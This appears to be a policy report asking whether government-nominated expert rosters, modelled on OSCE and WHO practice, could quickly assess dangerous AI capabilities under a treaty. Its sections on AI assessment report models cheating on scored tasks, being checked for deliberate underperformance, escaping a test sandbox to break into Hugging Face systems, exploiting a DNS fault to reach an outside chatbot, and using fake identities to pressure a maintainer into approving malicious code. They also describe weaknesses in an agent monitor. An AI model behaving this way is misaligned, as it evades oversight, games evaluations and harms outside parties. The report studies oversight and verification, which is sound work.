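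An imposed rapporteur may not be a national, resident or appointee of any state concerned, including the accusing states. Each government that joins the accusation therefore removes its own experts from consideration. Benedek, the 2020 rapporteur on Belarus, is from Austria, which was not among the 17 accusing states. In 2026 the rapporteur on Georgia came from the University of Warsaw, and Poland had not joined the 23 states accusing Georgia. Both Austria and Poland have supported other missions, so governments may sometimes stay out of a coalition to keep a good candidate eligible.

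### Six weeks from request to report

The table covers seven missions. The days run from the formal request to the report's presentation to OSCE members or its publication.

| Subject | States requesting | Request | Presented or published | Days | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus after its election | 17 | 17 September 2020 | 5 November 2020 | 49 | Belarus refused |
| War in Ukraine, to 1 April 2022 | 45 | 3 March 2022 | 13 April 2022 | 41 | No visit |
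| War in Ukraine, to 25 June 2022 | 45 | 2 June 2022 | 14 July 2022 | 42 | Ukrainian-held areas |
| Transfer of Ukrainian children | 45 | 30 March 2023 | 4 May 2023 | 35 | Ukrainian-held areas |
| Detention of Ukrainian civilians | 45 | 29 February 2024 | 25 April 2024 | 56 | Ukrainian-held areas |
| Human rights in Georgia | 23 | 29 January 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 42 | Two days of meetings in Tbilisi |
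| Indoctrination of Ukrainian children | 41 | 14 May 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 56 | Russia refused to cooperate |

The dates for Ukraine up to 2024 come from Bílková and Šteinerte. OSCE (2020) gives the date of the Belarus presentation, and ODIHR's *Experts present Moscow Mechanism report on Ukrainian children to OSCE Permanent Council* (2026) covers the latest mission.

The median OSCE mission in the table took 42 days. In 2013, the UN team bound for Syria took 151 days just to arrive. The comparison favors the OSCE because its experts mostly interview people and read documents, and do not have to carry blood and soil samples to laboratories. Still, every OSCE mission in the table took eight weeks or less, including those that the accused state boycotted.

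The experts worked for only part of that time. For the first Ukraine mission, Ukraine took 11 days to appoint three experts, who worked for 21 days, and the report became public nine days later. For Georgia, the rapporteur started 13 days after the request and finished 13 days later. Georgia's comments and the report's circulation took the remaining 16 days. The fastest appointment, in June 2022, took five days. Choosing three people from an existing list can evidently take a week or more. Benedek suggests alerting likely experts before governments make the formal request.

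The deadlines also limit what a mission can cover. The first Ukraine mission had to stop collecting evidence around the time the killings in Bucha came to light, so governments set up a second mission largely to cover them. Benedek thinks governments usually set mandates that are too broad for the time allowed. Experts cope by narrowing the work themselves. In 2022, a mission with a very broad mandate on human rights in Russia confined itself to the country's laws and administrative practice.

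### Investigating from outside

A government could once stop an investigation under the Moscow Mechanism by refusing access. In 1993 a mission on Serbia and Montenegro produced nothing because the Yugoslav government would not cooperate. A decade later, a rapporteur wrote a substantial report on Turkmenistan without its government's help, and later experts have had much better tools for working remotely.

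Benedek (2020) investigated Belarus alone in 14 days for the *OSCE Rapporteur's Report under the Moscow Mechanism on Alleged Human Rights Violations*. He asked to visit, but Belarus declined to take part. He interviewed people online, and ODIHR set up an email address that received more than 700 submissions. He also used reports by local election observers. He concluded that the election had not been transparent, free or fair, and that human rights abuses were "massive and systematic and proven beyond doubt".

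That is very strong language for one person working remotely for two weeks. The submissions came only from people who chose to send them, and Benedek could not inspect a prison or question an official. But the crackdown took place in public and had thousands of victims and witnesses, so he could establish that it happened without entering Belarus. The later Ukraine missions used a more cautious standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", which is enough to conclude that a state broke the law but not to convict an individual.

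The Ukraine experts could not enter Russian-held territory or reach some of the victims and witnesses. From the second mission onwards, they visited places under Ukrainian control, including Bucha. They relied on officials, international organisations and campaign groups, and studied Russia's public statements because Russia would not respond to the experts. Benedek adds that satellite images and methods of locating where photographs were taken have improved this kind of work, though experts with two or three weeks have little time to use them. They often depend on interviews recorded by campaign groups, which they have to check against other sources.

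Collecting evidence remotely can save a team the weeks or months it might spend negotiating entry, if the important evidence has already left the accused state's control. For example, the 2026 mission on Ukrainian children had to examine Russian legislation and the school curricula imposed in occupied areas, and refugees can give their accounts from anywhere. This approach is much less useful when the evidence stays in a locked building, as an AI developer's training records would.

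Some questions also need a different kind of expert. For her *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights* (2026), Grzebyk had access to Georgia and met officials and opposition politicians in Tbilisi. She found "marked democratic backsliding" and a pattern of violence against protesters and journalists. She recommended that Georgia cooperate with the OPCW to clarify allegations that the authorities had used chemicals against protesters, which a lawyer with two weeks could not have settled herself.

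### When the accusers choose the investigator

Russia and Belarus call the Mechanism outdated and redundant, and have questioned the experts' competence, independence and integrity. Georgia cooperated with the mission but rejected its findings. The Messenger's *Kobakhidze Rejects OSCE Report on Georgia, Calls Findings 'Pre-Written'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze also accused Grzebyk of concealing a conflict of interest. According to InterPressNews' *The Government of Georgia expresses deep concern over the report*, his government complained of factual errors, selective interpretation and political bias.

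Governments that dislike a finding often attack its author. These complaints prove little by themselves, but the procedure for imposed missions gives them some basis. The accusing states write the mandate, choose the first rapporteur and pay most of the costs. The mandate may also be worded as if the main accusation were true. The 2026 mission, for instance, was to establish facts "related to the militarization and indoctrination of Ukrainian children by the Russian Federation".

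Bílková and Šteinerte respond to the charge of bias by saying that states appoint the experts but cannot instruct them. Experts serve in their personal capacity and decide whom to interview and what to write, while ODIHR provides only administrative and logistical support. Both have worked under these rules and describe them fairly. The accused state's right to name a second rapporteur is probably a better answer to the charge. Belarus in 2020 and Georgia in 2026 each had a single rapporteur chosen by its accusers because neither appointed its own.

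The Mechanism is harder to defend on conflicts of interest. The Moscow Document bars people with certain ties of nationality, residence or appointment, but it doesn't require experts to declare consultancies, political activity or past statements about the accused government. A published declaration would have made Kobakhidze's accusation easier to check.

States also tend to choose the same people. One expert served on all four Ukraine missions up to 2024, and the last two missions had the same members. Elīna Šteinerte, one of those members, was also among the experts who presented the 2026 report on children. Bílková and Šteinerte argue that people who already know each other's methods don't need time for introductions, which matters when they have only three weeks. But an accused government may suspect that its accusers keep choosing experts whose previous conclusions they liked.

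The reports are public and normally explain their methods and sources. Benedek would like more information about rapporteurs' expertise, and points out that there are no rules on protecting witnesses and evidence. The OSCE keeps no record of the evidence beyond the report itself, so a sceptical government cannot check the interviews, although sharing the interview records might endanger the witnesses.

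The OSCE cannot easily act on the findings because that would usually require consensus, but others have used them. Following a recommendation in Benedek's 2020 report, nineteen states backed a platform that collects evidence of crimes in Belarus. The European Court of Human Rights has also relied on the Mechanism's reports.

### The WHO's roster and its Emergency Committees

The WHO's experts normally assess evidence that others have gathered rather than investigating themselves. They advise the Director-General, who makes the decision. The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country.

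Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO Director-General keeps a roster of experts in all relevant fields. He selects most of them himself, but each state is entitled to have one expert appointed at its request.

When an outbreak looks serious, the Director-General selects an Emergency Committee from the roster and, if necessary, from the WHO's other expert panels. The selection must take account of the expertise needed and geographical balance. The committee advises on whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

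At least one member of the committee should be an expert nominated by the affected state, whereas the test-ban treaty keeps the inspected state's nationals off the team. An expert from the affected country may know its hospitals and laboratories better than the other members do, and the government will find it harder to complain that it was ignored. The arrangement is fairly safe because one member cannot block advice, and the advice does not bind the Director-General. The affected state may also present its views to the committee, but it cannot delay the meeting to prepare them.

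Members serve in their personal capacity. Before taking part, they declare interests such as research funding, consultancies and shares. WHO staff review these declarations and ask about conflicts again at the meeting. An expert with a serious conflict can be left out of the discussion.

The committee can meet remotely, so nobody has to arrange visas or negotiate access. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the first under these rules, Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 25 April, the day the committee first met. But the members depend heavily on what the affected government has chosen to share.

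### The divided COVID-19 meeting

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020, about three weeks after the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Its members were split almost evenly on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked them to meet again the next day, when China closed off Wuhan, but they remained divided.

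Members who wanted to wait could cite the small number of cases abroad and the lack of confirmed transmission between people outside China. Several also objected that having to recommend either a full emergency or nothing was too "restrictive and binary", and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

Tedros did not declare an emergency on 23 January. The committee met again on 30 January, when China had confirmed more than 7,700 cases and the virus had reached 18 other countries. This time the committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

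The delay lasted eight days from the first meeting. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Critics, most prominently the US government, accused the WHO of deferring to China. The split among the experts is some evidence that the case for waiting was not merely political, although their information came largely from the Chinese authorities. The panel also found that many countries did little in February, after the declaration, so an earlier declaration might have changed less than the eight-day delay suggests.

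### Mpox and the power to overrule

The Regulations had allowed Tedros to declare an emergency on 23 January 2020 without the committee's support. He first declared one without that support two and a half years later, over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading quickly in countries where it had rarely appeared before.

The WHO's emergency committee on mpox met on 23 June 2022 and advised against declaring an international emergency. It met again on 21 July and could not agree, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour. Two days later the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. By then, 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases. The WHO published the arguments on both sides, which included doubts about whether the disease threatened the wider population and concern that waiting would miss the chance to stop it.

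The committee was useful even though the Director-General could ignore its advice. He could see how closely the members were divided and why, which was more useful than a bare yes or no. The members did not have to agree, so they had no need to weaken their advice until everyone could accept it. The Director-General was also responsible for the decision and had to give public reasons for it.

Separating advice from decision lets the organisation act even when its experts are deadlocked, but it does not guarantee speed. Tedros faced a divided committee in both cases and waited in one of them. The separation also moves political pressure from the experts to the official, who needs the cooperation of the governments that a declaration may harm.

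At the OSCE, by contrast, experts make the factual findings and governments decide what to do about them. That suits questions about past events, such as whether police beat prisoners. Declaring an emergency also requires judging how much risk to accept while the evidence is incomplete, and scientists have no special authority to make that judgement for everyone else.

### Secrecy and the 2025 amendments

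In 2009 the WHO kept the names of its swine flu committee members secret, saying it wanted to protect them from outside influence. The secrecy damaged public trust. Governments had bought large amounts of vaccine for a pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared, and critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the experts. The WHO released the names only when the pandemic ended in August 2010. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest.

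The WHO now publishes committee members' names, but its meetings remain closed. This lets members speak freely and protects information that governments share in confidence, but it also means outsiders usually see only a summary of the discussion. The detailed account of the mpox disagreement in 2022 was a clear improvement on the short statements of January 2020 and did no obvious harm.

Amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The Director-General also takes the committee's advice on whether to declare a pandemic emergency, but makes the final decision.

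Governments have added a level above a full emergency, which may help them recognise the worst outbreaks. It would not have solved the committee's problem in January 2020, because the members who hesitated then wanted a level below a full emergency. A committee with early and incomplete evidence still has to advise for or against an emergency.

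## Who assesses dangerous AI capabilities now, 2023 to 2026

Most of the people who assess whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon work at AI companies, government institutes or a few non-profit organisations. They usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Neither the OSCE nor the WHO has experts who could make this assessment.

Britain opened the first government institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to METR's website, it also partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Investigators who wanted experienced testers with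 no ties to the developers or governments involved would have few to choose from.

### How an assessment works

Assessors begin with a specific threat, because "Could this model help a terrorist?" is too vague to test. They describe who the attacker is, what the attacker already knows and which steps an attack would require. They then identify the steps that stop people today and write tasks that measure whether the model helps with them. A model may answer virology exam questions very well and still be little help to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying.

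Next, assessors need access to the model. If they test only the public version, they may learn only that its safeguards refuse dangerous requests. If the model is unreleased, they also have to set up security controls and learn an unfamiliar interface. Some evidence comes from the developer's staff and files. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company provided existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

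Before the main tests, assessors try to draw out the model's full ability, a step specialists call elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this process for software tasks. METR staff run the model on a small practice set and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. They then fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

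The main tests use a separate, larger set of tasks. METR runs the model six times on each, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take about a day, but the equipment breaks down and some tasks need repair. Staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and several people review the suspicious ones. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

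Testing whether a model helps people in a laboratory takes longer than testing it on tasks that a computer can score, because organisers have to recruit volunteers, give only some of them the model and compare the results. Active Site, a research organisation, ran such a trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025. It found no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed a series of virology tasks. By the time it published the results in early 2026, developers had released stronger models.

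Assessors also have to check whether a model is doing badly on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used another AI to read the model's written reasoning for signs of this. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, though the same check revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist about anything that could have made the results misleading. METR found the answers reassuring, but a suspicious government would probably want proof that they were true.

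Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence shows a dangerous capability. Test scores are seldom enough, because assessors must also consider what the tests left out, how skilled the attacker would be and whether better tools would have raised the scores.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of outside access is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than expected.

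METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but was allowed to use Anthropic's models for free.

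METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic controlled it. Midway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. It could also delete any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

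The explanation is plausible, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development would work against the aim of making AI safer. However, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. The UN team in Syria published the dimensions of the rockets it found so that outsiders could check its reasoning, but an AI team may often be unable to publish comparable details.

METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's deletions could affect its future access, a pressure that would remain even if no assessor wanted a job at the company.

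Shorter visits can still be useful. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

Assessors don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. The findings may well be right, but the Chinese government would have had little reason to accept a US agency's assessment of a Chinese competitor as neutral.

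Testing can itself be risky, so an international team would need a secure place to work as well as skilled testers. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Disagreement over a threshold

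METR's work at Anthropic also shows that even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that two conditions must hold for Anthropic to meet it. Its models must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than extra computing or other resources, must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

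METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

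Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the deleted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's figures can support either view because a rate of two lies well inside the interval. The earlier period METR used for comparison, March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the one the policy requires. If a capability trigger, the agreed level at which training must halt, had used the same wording, Anthropic and its critics could each have cited the same report to support their position.

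The two organisations also differed over an earlier set of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review appeared in November, so any warning came almost four months after the models it concerned.

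These were friendly disagreements, and no treaty required Anthropic to stop work. If one had, its drafters would have had to specify in advance what to measure, which period to compare it with, and whether uncertainty should count against the developer.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve to a model's results to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

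GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clearer instructions than most real work.

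The longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that they now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

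The table shows how much the longest horizons would grow during various delays if the faster trend continued.

| Delay | Length | Growth in the longest time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A METR evaluation, at the upper end of its usual minimum | 2 weeks | 9% |
| The median OSCE mission, from request to report | 42 days | 30% |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 78 days | 64% |
| The EU's wait for access to Anthropic's most powerful model | 3 months | 78% |
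| Syria's request to the UN team's arrival in 2013 | 151 days | 160% |

These figures describe progress across the industry, and abilities relevant to biological weapons may improve at a different rate. A finished model doesn't get 9 per cent better while experts test it, although better tools can make it more capable. The trend matters most when investigators have to assess a model still in training, or when the developer can replace the model before they finish. After five months, a correct finding about the original model might be nearly useless.

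Faster progress also makes capabilities harder to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours. At the start of the year, its task set included 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Timing people on such long tasks is slow and expensive, because experts must be paid for several days' work and may not finish.

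Some important work has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR asked models to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A capability finding that relied only on automatic tests could therefore overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

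### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Outside assessments take weeks, but a developer can stop its own training much faster. OpenAI did so after a series of incidents in which its models got past the controls meant to contain them.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on its newest model for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had also paused its largest planned run of such training. OpenAI was concerned that its next model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

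The next pause began on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives an account based on OpenAI's own reports. An agent in training found a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it.

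OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

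The pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most important work for 11 days and then continue. A standard METR evaluation takes about as long. An outside team with access from the first morning might just have finished its tests by the time training resumed, but a team that still had to arrange visas and confidentiality agreements would have missed the pause.

Since then, OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents this as one of several overlapping safeguards. A halt order from an international body could in principle take effect just as quickly, if OpenAI chose or was obliged to follow it. Deciding whether to give the order and when to lift it would take longer.

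In September OpenAI made both decisions itself, but it has since argued for more formal rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In a policy statement, OpenAI also promises to push for compatible international ways of measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop, which raises the question of who would check the measurements.

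### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest thing to pooled international expertise is a network of government AI institutes. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

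The network held three joint testing exercises between its launch and July 2025. The first was a small pilot, and the second compared how models behaved in different languages. In the third, the institutes tested AI agents. One group looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at cybersecurity.

The main purpose was to compare methods. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because they gave it different tools, allowed it more attempts or judged a doubtful answer differently. Finding these differences before a crisis, as chemical laboratories do by testing identical samples, would help experts from several countries agree on what a result means.

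Each institute chooses its own staff for these exercises and applies its own conflict-of-interest rules, so there is no shared list of approved individuals. The institutes can test a model if its weights are public or its developer cooperates. The network has no power to demand access or investigate an accusation against one of its members.

### The EU and UN panels

The EU's scientific panel has a more direct route to an investigation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects up to 60 AI experts for the panel from people who apply. Members must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. They must also publish a declaration of interests, which experts on the UN Secretary-General's roster still don't have to do.

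The panel can send the AI Office, part of the Commission, a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. The AI Office may then ask the developer for information and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission may appoint outside experts for the evaluation, including panel members, and can fine a company that refuses access.

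No other international arrangement for AI combines independent experts with a legal power to examine a particular model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A developer in California or Hangzhou that keeps a dangerous model for its own use might not be covered, even though the model may be most dangerous before release. The threat of a fine also works better against a company with European customers than against a foreign government's laboratory.

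The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership and much weaker powers. The Secretary-General recommended its 40 members from an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them, with no more than two from the same country or institution. They have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts.

The panel's job is to review existing research and publish an annual report on the capabilities, risks and benefits of non-military AI. It has no right to enter a company, test a model or rule on an allegation. Its members could help governments understand a capability finding, but the General Assembly did not choose them as investigators, and some, such as economists, may never have tested a model.

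| | Network of institutes | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts experts forward | Each institute selects its own staff | Experts apply | Candidates respond to an open call |
| Who appoints them | Each institute | European Commission | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
| Conflicts of interest | Each institute's own rules | Independence from AI providers and public declarations | Disclosure of conflicts |
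| Can it examine a particular model? | Yes, if the weights are public or the developer agrees | It can alert the AI Office, which can demand access | No |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

None of these bodies gives the United States and China a way to investigate each other's models. In September 2026, the two countries agreed on a dialogue and an AI incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council. The quoted passages don't mention an expert group.

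*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese official called to report that a model had escaped from a laboratory, the Americans would learn about it sooner but would still have no agreed way to check whether the account was complete. Each government would have to rely on its own specialists and intelligence, unless the two had already agreed on who could examine the model.

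## Would a state-nominated roster suit an AI capability finding?

Several published proposals would set in advance who may examine a suspect model, but they cover chips in much more detail than they cover people. The most detailed is the draft superintelligence treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

### Who would do the work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes separate roles for inspectors, treaty officials and auditors. American and Chinese inspectors would have to attend every training run large enough to need monitoring and approve it in writing, and either side could refuse approval. The treaty body's officials would test finished models. The United States and China would also place auditors inside organisations whose permitted work resembled banned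 research.

The draft relies on something close to a roster for surprise inspections of suspected sites. The treaty body would work with member states to keep lists of approved inspectors, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the team. The host would then have 24 hours to let the team in. The article on these inspections doesn't specify who may propose inspectors, who checks them or who pays them.

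A surprise inspection would also need the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own companies. The treaty body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, whereas UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments and gave none back. American and Chinese developers would each have to assume that anything the inspectors reported would reach the other country's government.

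MIRI's team would prefer to limit what models can do, but it proposes limits on computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Many of the inspectors under its proposal would therefore count chips and check training code, whereas a capability finding needs people who can judge the model itself.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call such people assessors, to distinguish them from inspectors, who check buildings and hardware. The assessors would work in a data centre on neutral ground that both sides had examined. Software there would test the model without showing either side the other's secrets, and assessors would step in when the tests could not settle a question. For each judgement, an assessor could send out a single bit of information, indicating whether the model complied.

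Assessors will still remember what they learned after the software wipes the computer's memory. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for some years. They also consider having assessors live and work in isolation for years, but think this unworkable in most cases.

Even the milder rule would be very hard to combine with a state-nominated roster. Rosters are cheap to run because the experts have jobs to go back to, and for people who can test advanced models, those jobs are mostly at government institutes or AI companies. Few would volunteer for three weeks' work that would end their careers. Harack and colleagues also suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early in their tenure and less sensitive material later, which makes sense only for people with long appointments.

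Other proposals are less specific. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These people would mainly supply information that someone else would have to weigh. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that inspectors of AI developers would need specialised expertise, but leave the design of the inspecting institution to future work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats that design as mainly a political question.

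Governments have already nominated AI experts to one international panel. More than 30 countries and organisations chose representatives to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback on a text, so its members needed no access to secret models and did not have to accuse anyone.

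### A case, hour by hour

The following case is invented, including its staffing rules, except for the deadlines for the host's explanation and for access, which come from the MIRI draft. Suppose a treaty forbids further training of any model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The treaty body has a small office, no inspectors, and a roster of 200 experts nominated by governments.

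| Time since the allegation | Step |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A government accuses a company abroad |
| Hours 1 to 24 | The office contacts all 200 experts |
| Hours 24 to 48 | Employers decide whom to release |
| Hours 48 to 72 | The office checks nationality, conflicts, skills and clearances |
| Hour 120 | The host's deadline for explaining itself |
| Hour 144 | The team enters the site |
| Day 7 | The team sets up and checks that it has the right model |
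| Day 8 to day 14 or 21 | Testing |
| Two more days | Report and any dissent |
| Day 17 to day 24 | Decision |

The accusing government submits test results that a former employee copied. The results seem to show the model correcting mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure. The company replies that a trained biologist was asking the questions, so the test doesn't show whether the model could help untrained people.

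The duty officer must first decide whether to tell the experts which company is accused. They need the name to tell her whether they have a conflict of interest, but if she shares it, 200 people in dozens of countries will know about the accusation within hours, and someone may sell the company's shares or warn a friend who works there. If everyone on the roster had already declared their employers, investments, research grants and job applications, she could check for conflicts herself without naming the company.

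She also has to stop the evidence from changing. In the 24 hours before inspectors enter, the MIRI draft would let officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would help if someone tried to remove chips, but a company can send a model's weights out over a network. The host would have to pause the training run, preserve every saved version of the model and let someone monitor the network connections before anyone had established that the accusation was true.

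On Tuesday the officer asks employers to release the people who answered. A university can probably find someone to cover two lectures, but a government institute may need the same specialist that week to test a new model. A rival AI company might release its employee gladly, which should worry the officer more than a refusal because the company could benefit from a finding against its competitor.

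Wednesday's conflict-of-interest checks are harder for AI experts than for chemists. An expert may have worked for the accused company, hold shares in a competitor or rely on free access to the company's models for research. Even METR had such a conflict to disclose after its work at Anthropic. If the officer excludes everyone with any connection to a leading developer, she may exclude most of the people who can do the work.

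By then it is too late to start a security clearance, which can take months. It is also unclear whose clearance would count. The host has no reason to trust a background check by the accuser's ally, so the treaty body would need its own standard that both sides had accepted before the crisis.

By hour 72 the officer has three names. The host uses the full five days the draft allows for an explanation, the council approves the inspection immediately, and the team enters 24 hours later. If the accuser had skipped the explanation stage and gone straight to the council, access could have begun on Tuesday, before the officer had a team. In Syria, the argument over access took 132 days and staffing took at most 19, but under a treaty that guaranteed access within a day, staffing would cause the delay.

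However, the guarantee may not hold. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that no state has ever used that right.

Once inside, the team must confirm that it has the right model. Harack and colleagues describe a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that is calculated from the model's file and changes if the file is altered in any way. If the company had deposited a fingerprint of each saved version during training, the team could recalculate it and detect a substitution. Without one, the company could hand over a weaker version, leaving the team to look for the stronger one in the training records. The team would also need test equipment that neither government controlled, because UNSCOM lost control of its intercepts to the country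 that owned the equipment.

Testing takes METR one to two weeks when the developer cooperates. That leaves no time for the most direct test of this trigger, which is to give untrained volunteers the model and see how they do in a laboratory. The team would have to rely on automated tests, its own judgement of the model's answers and whatever trials the developer had already run.

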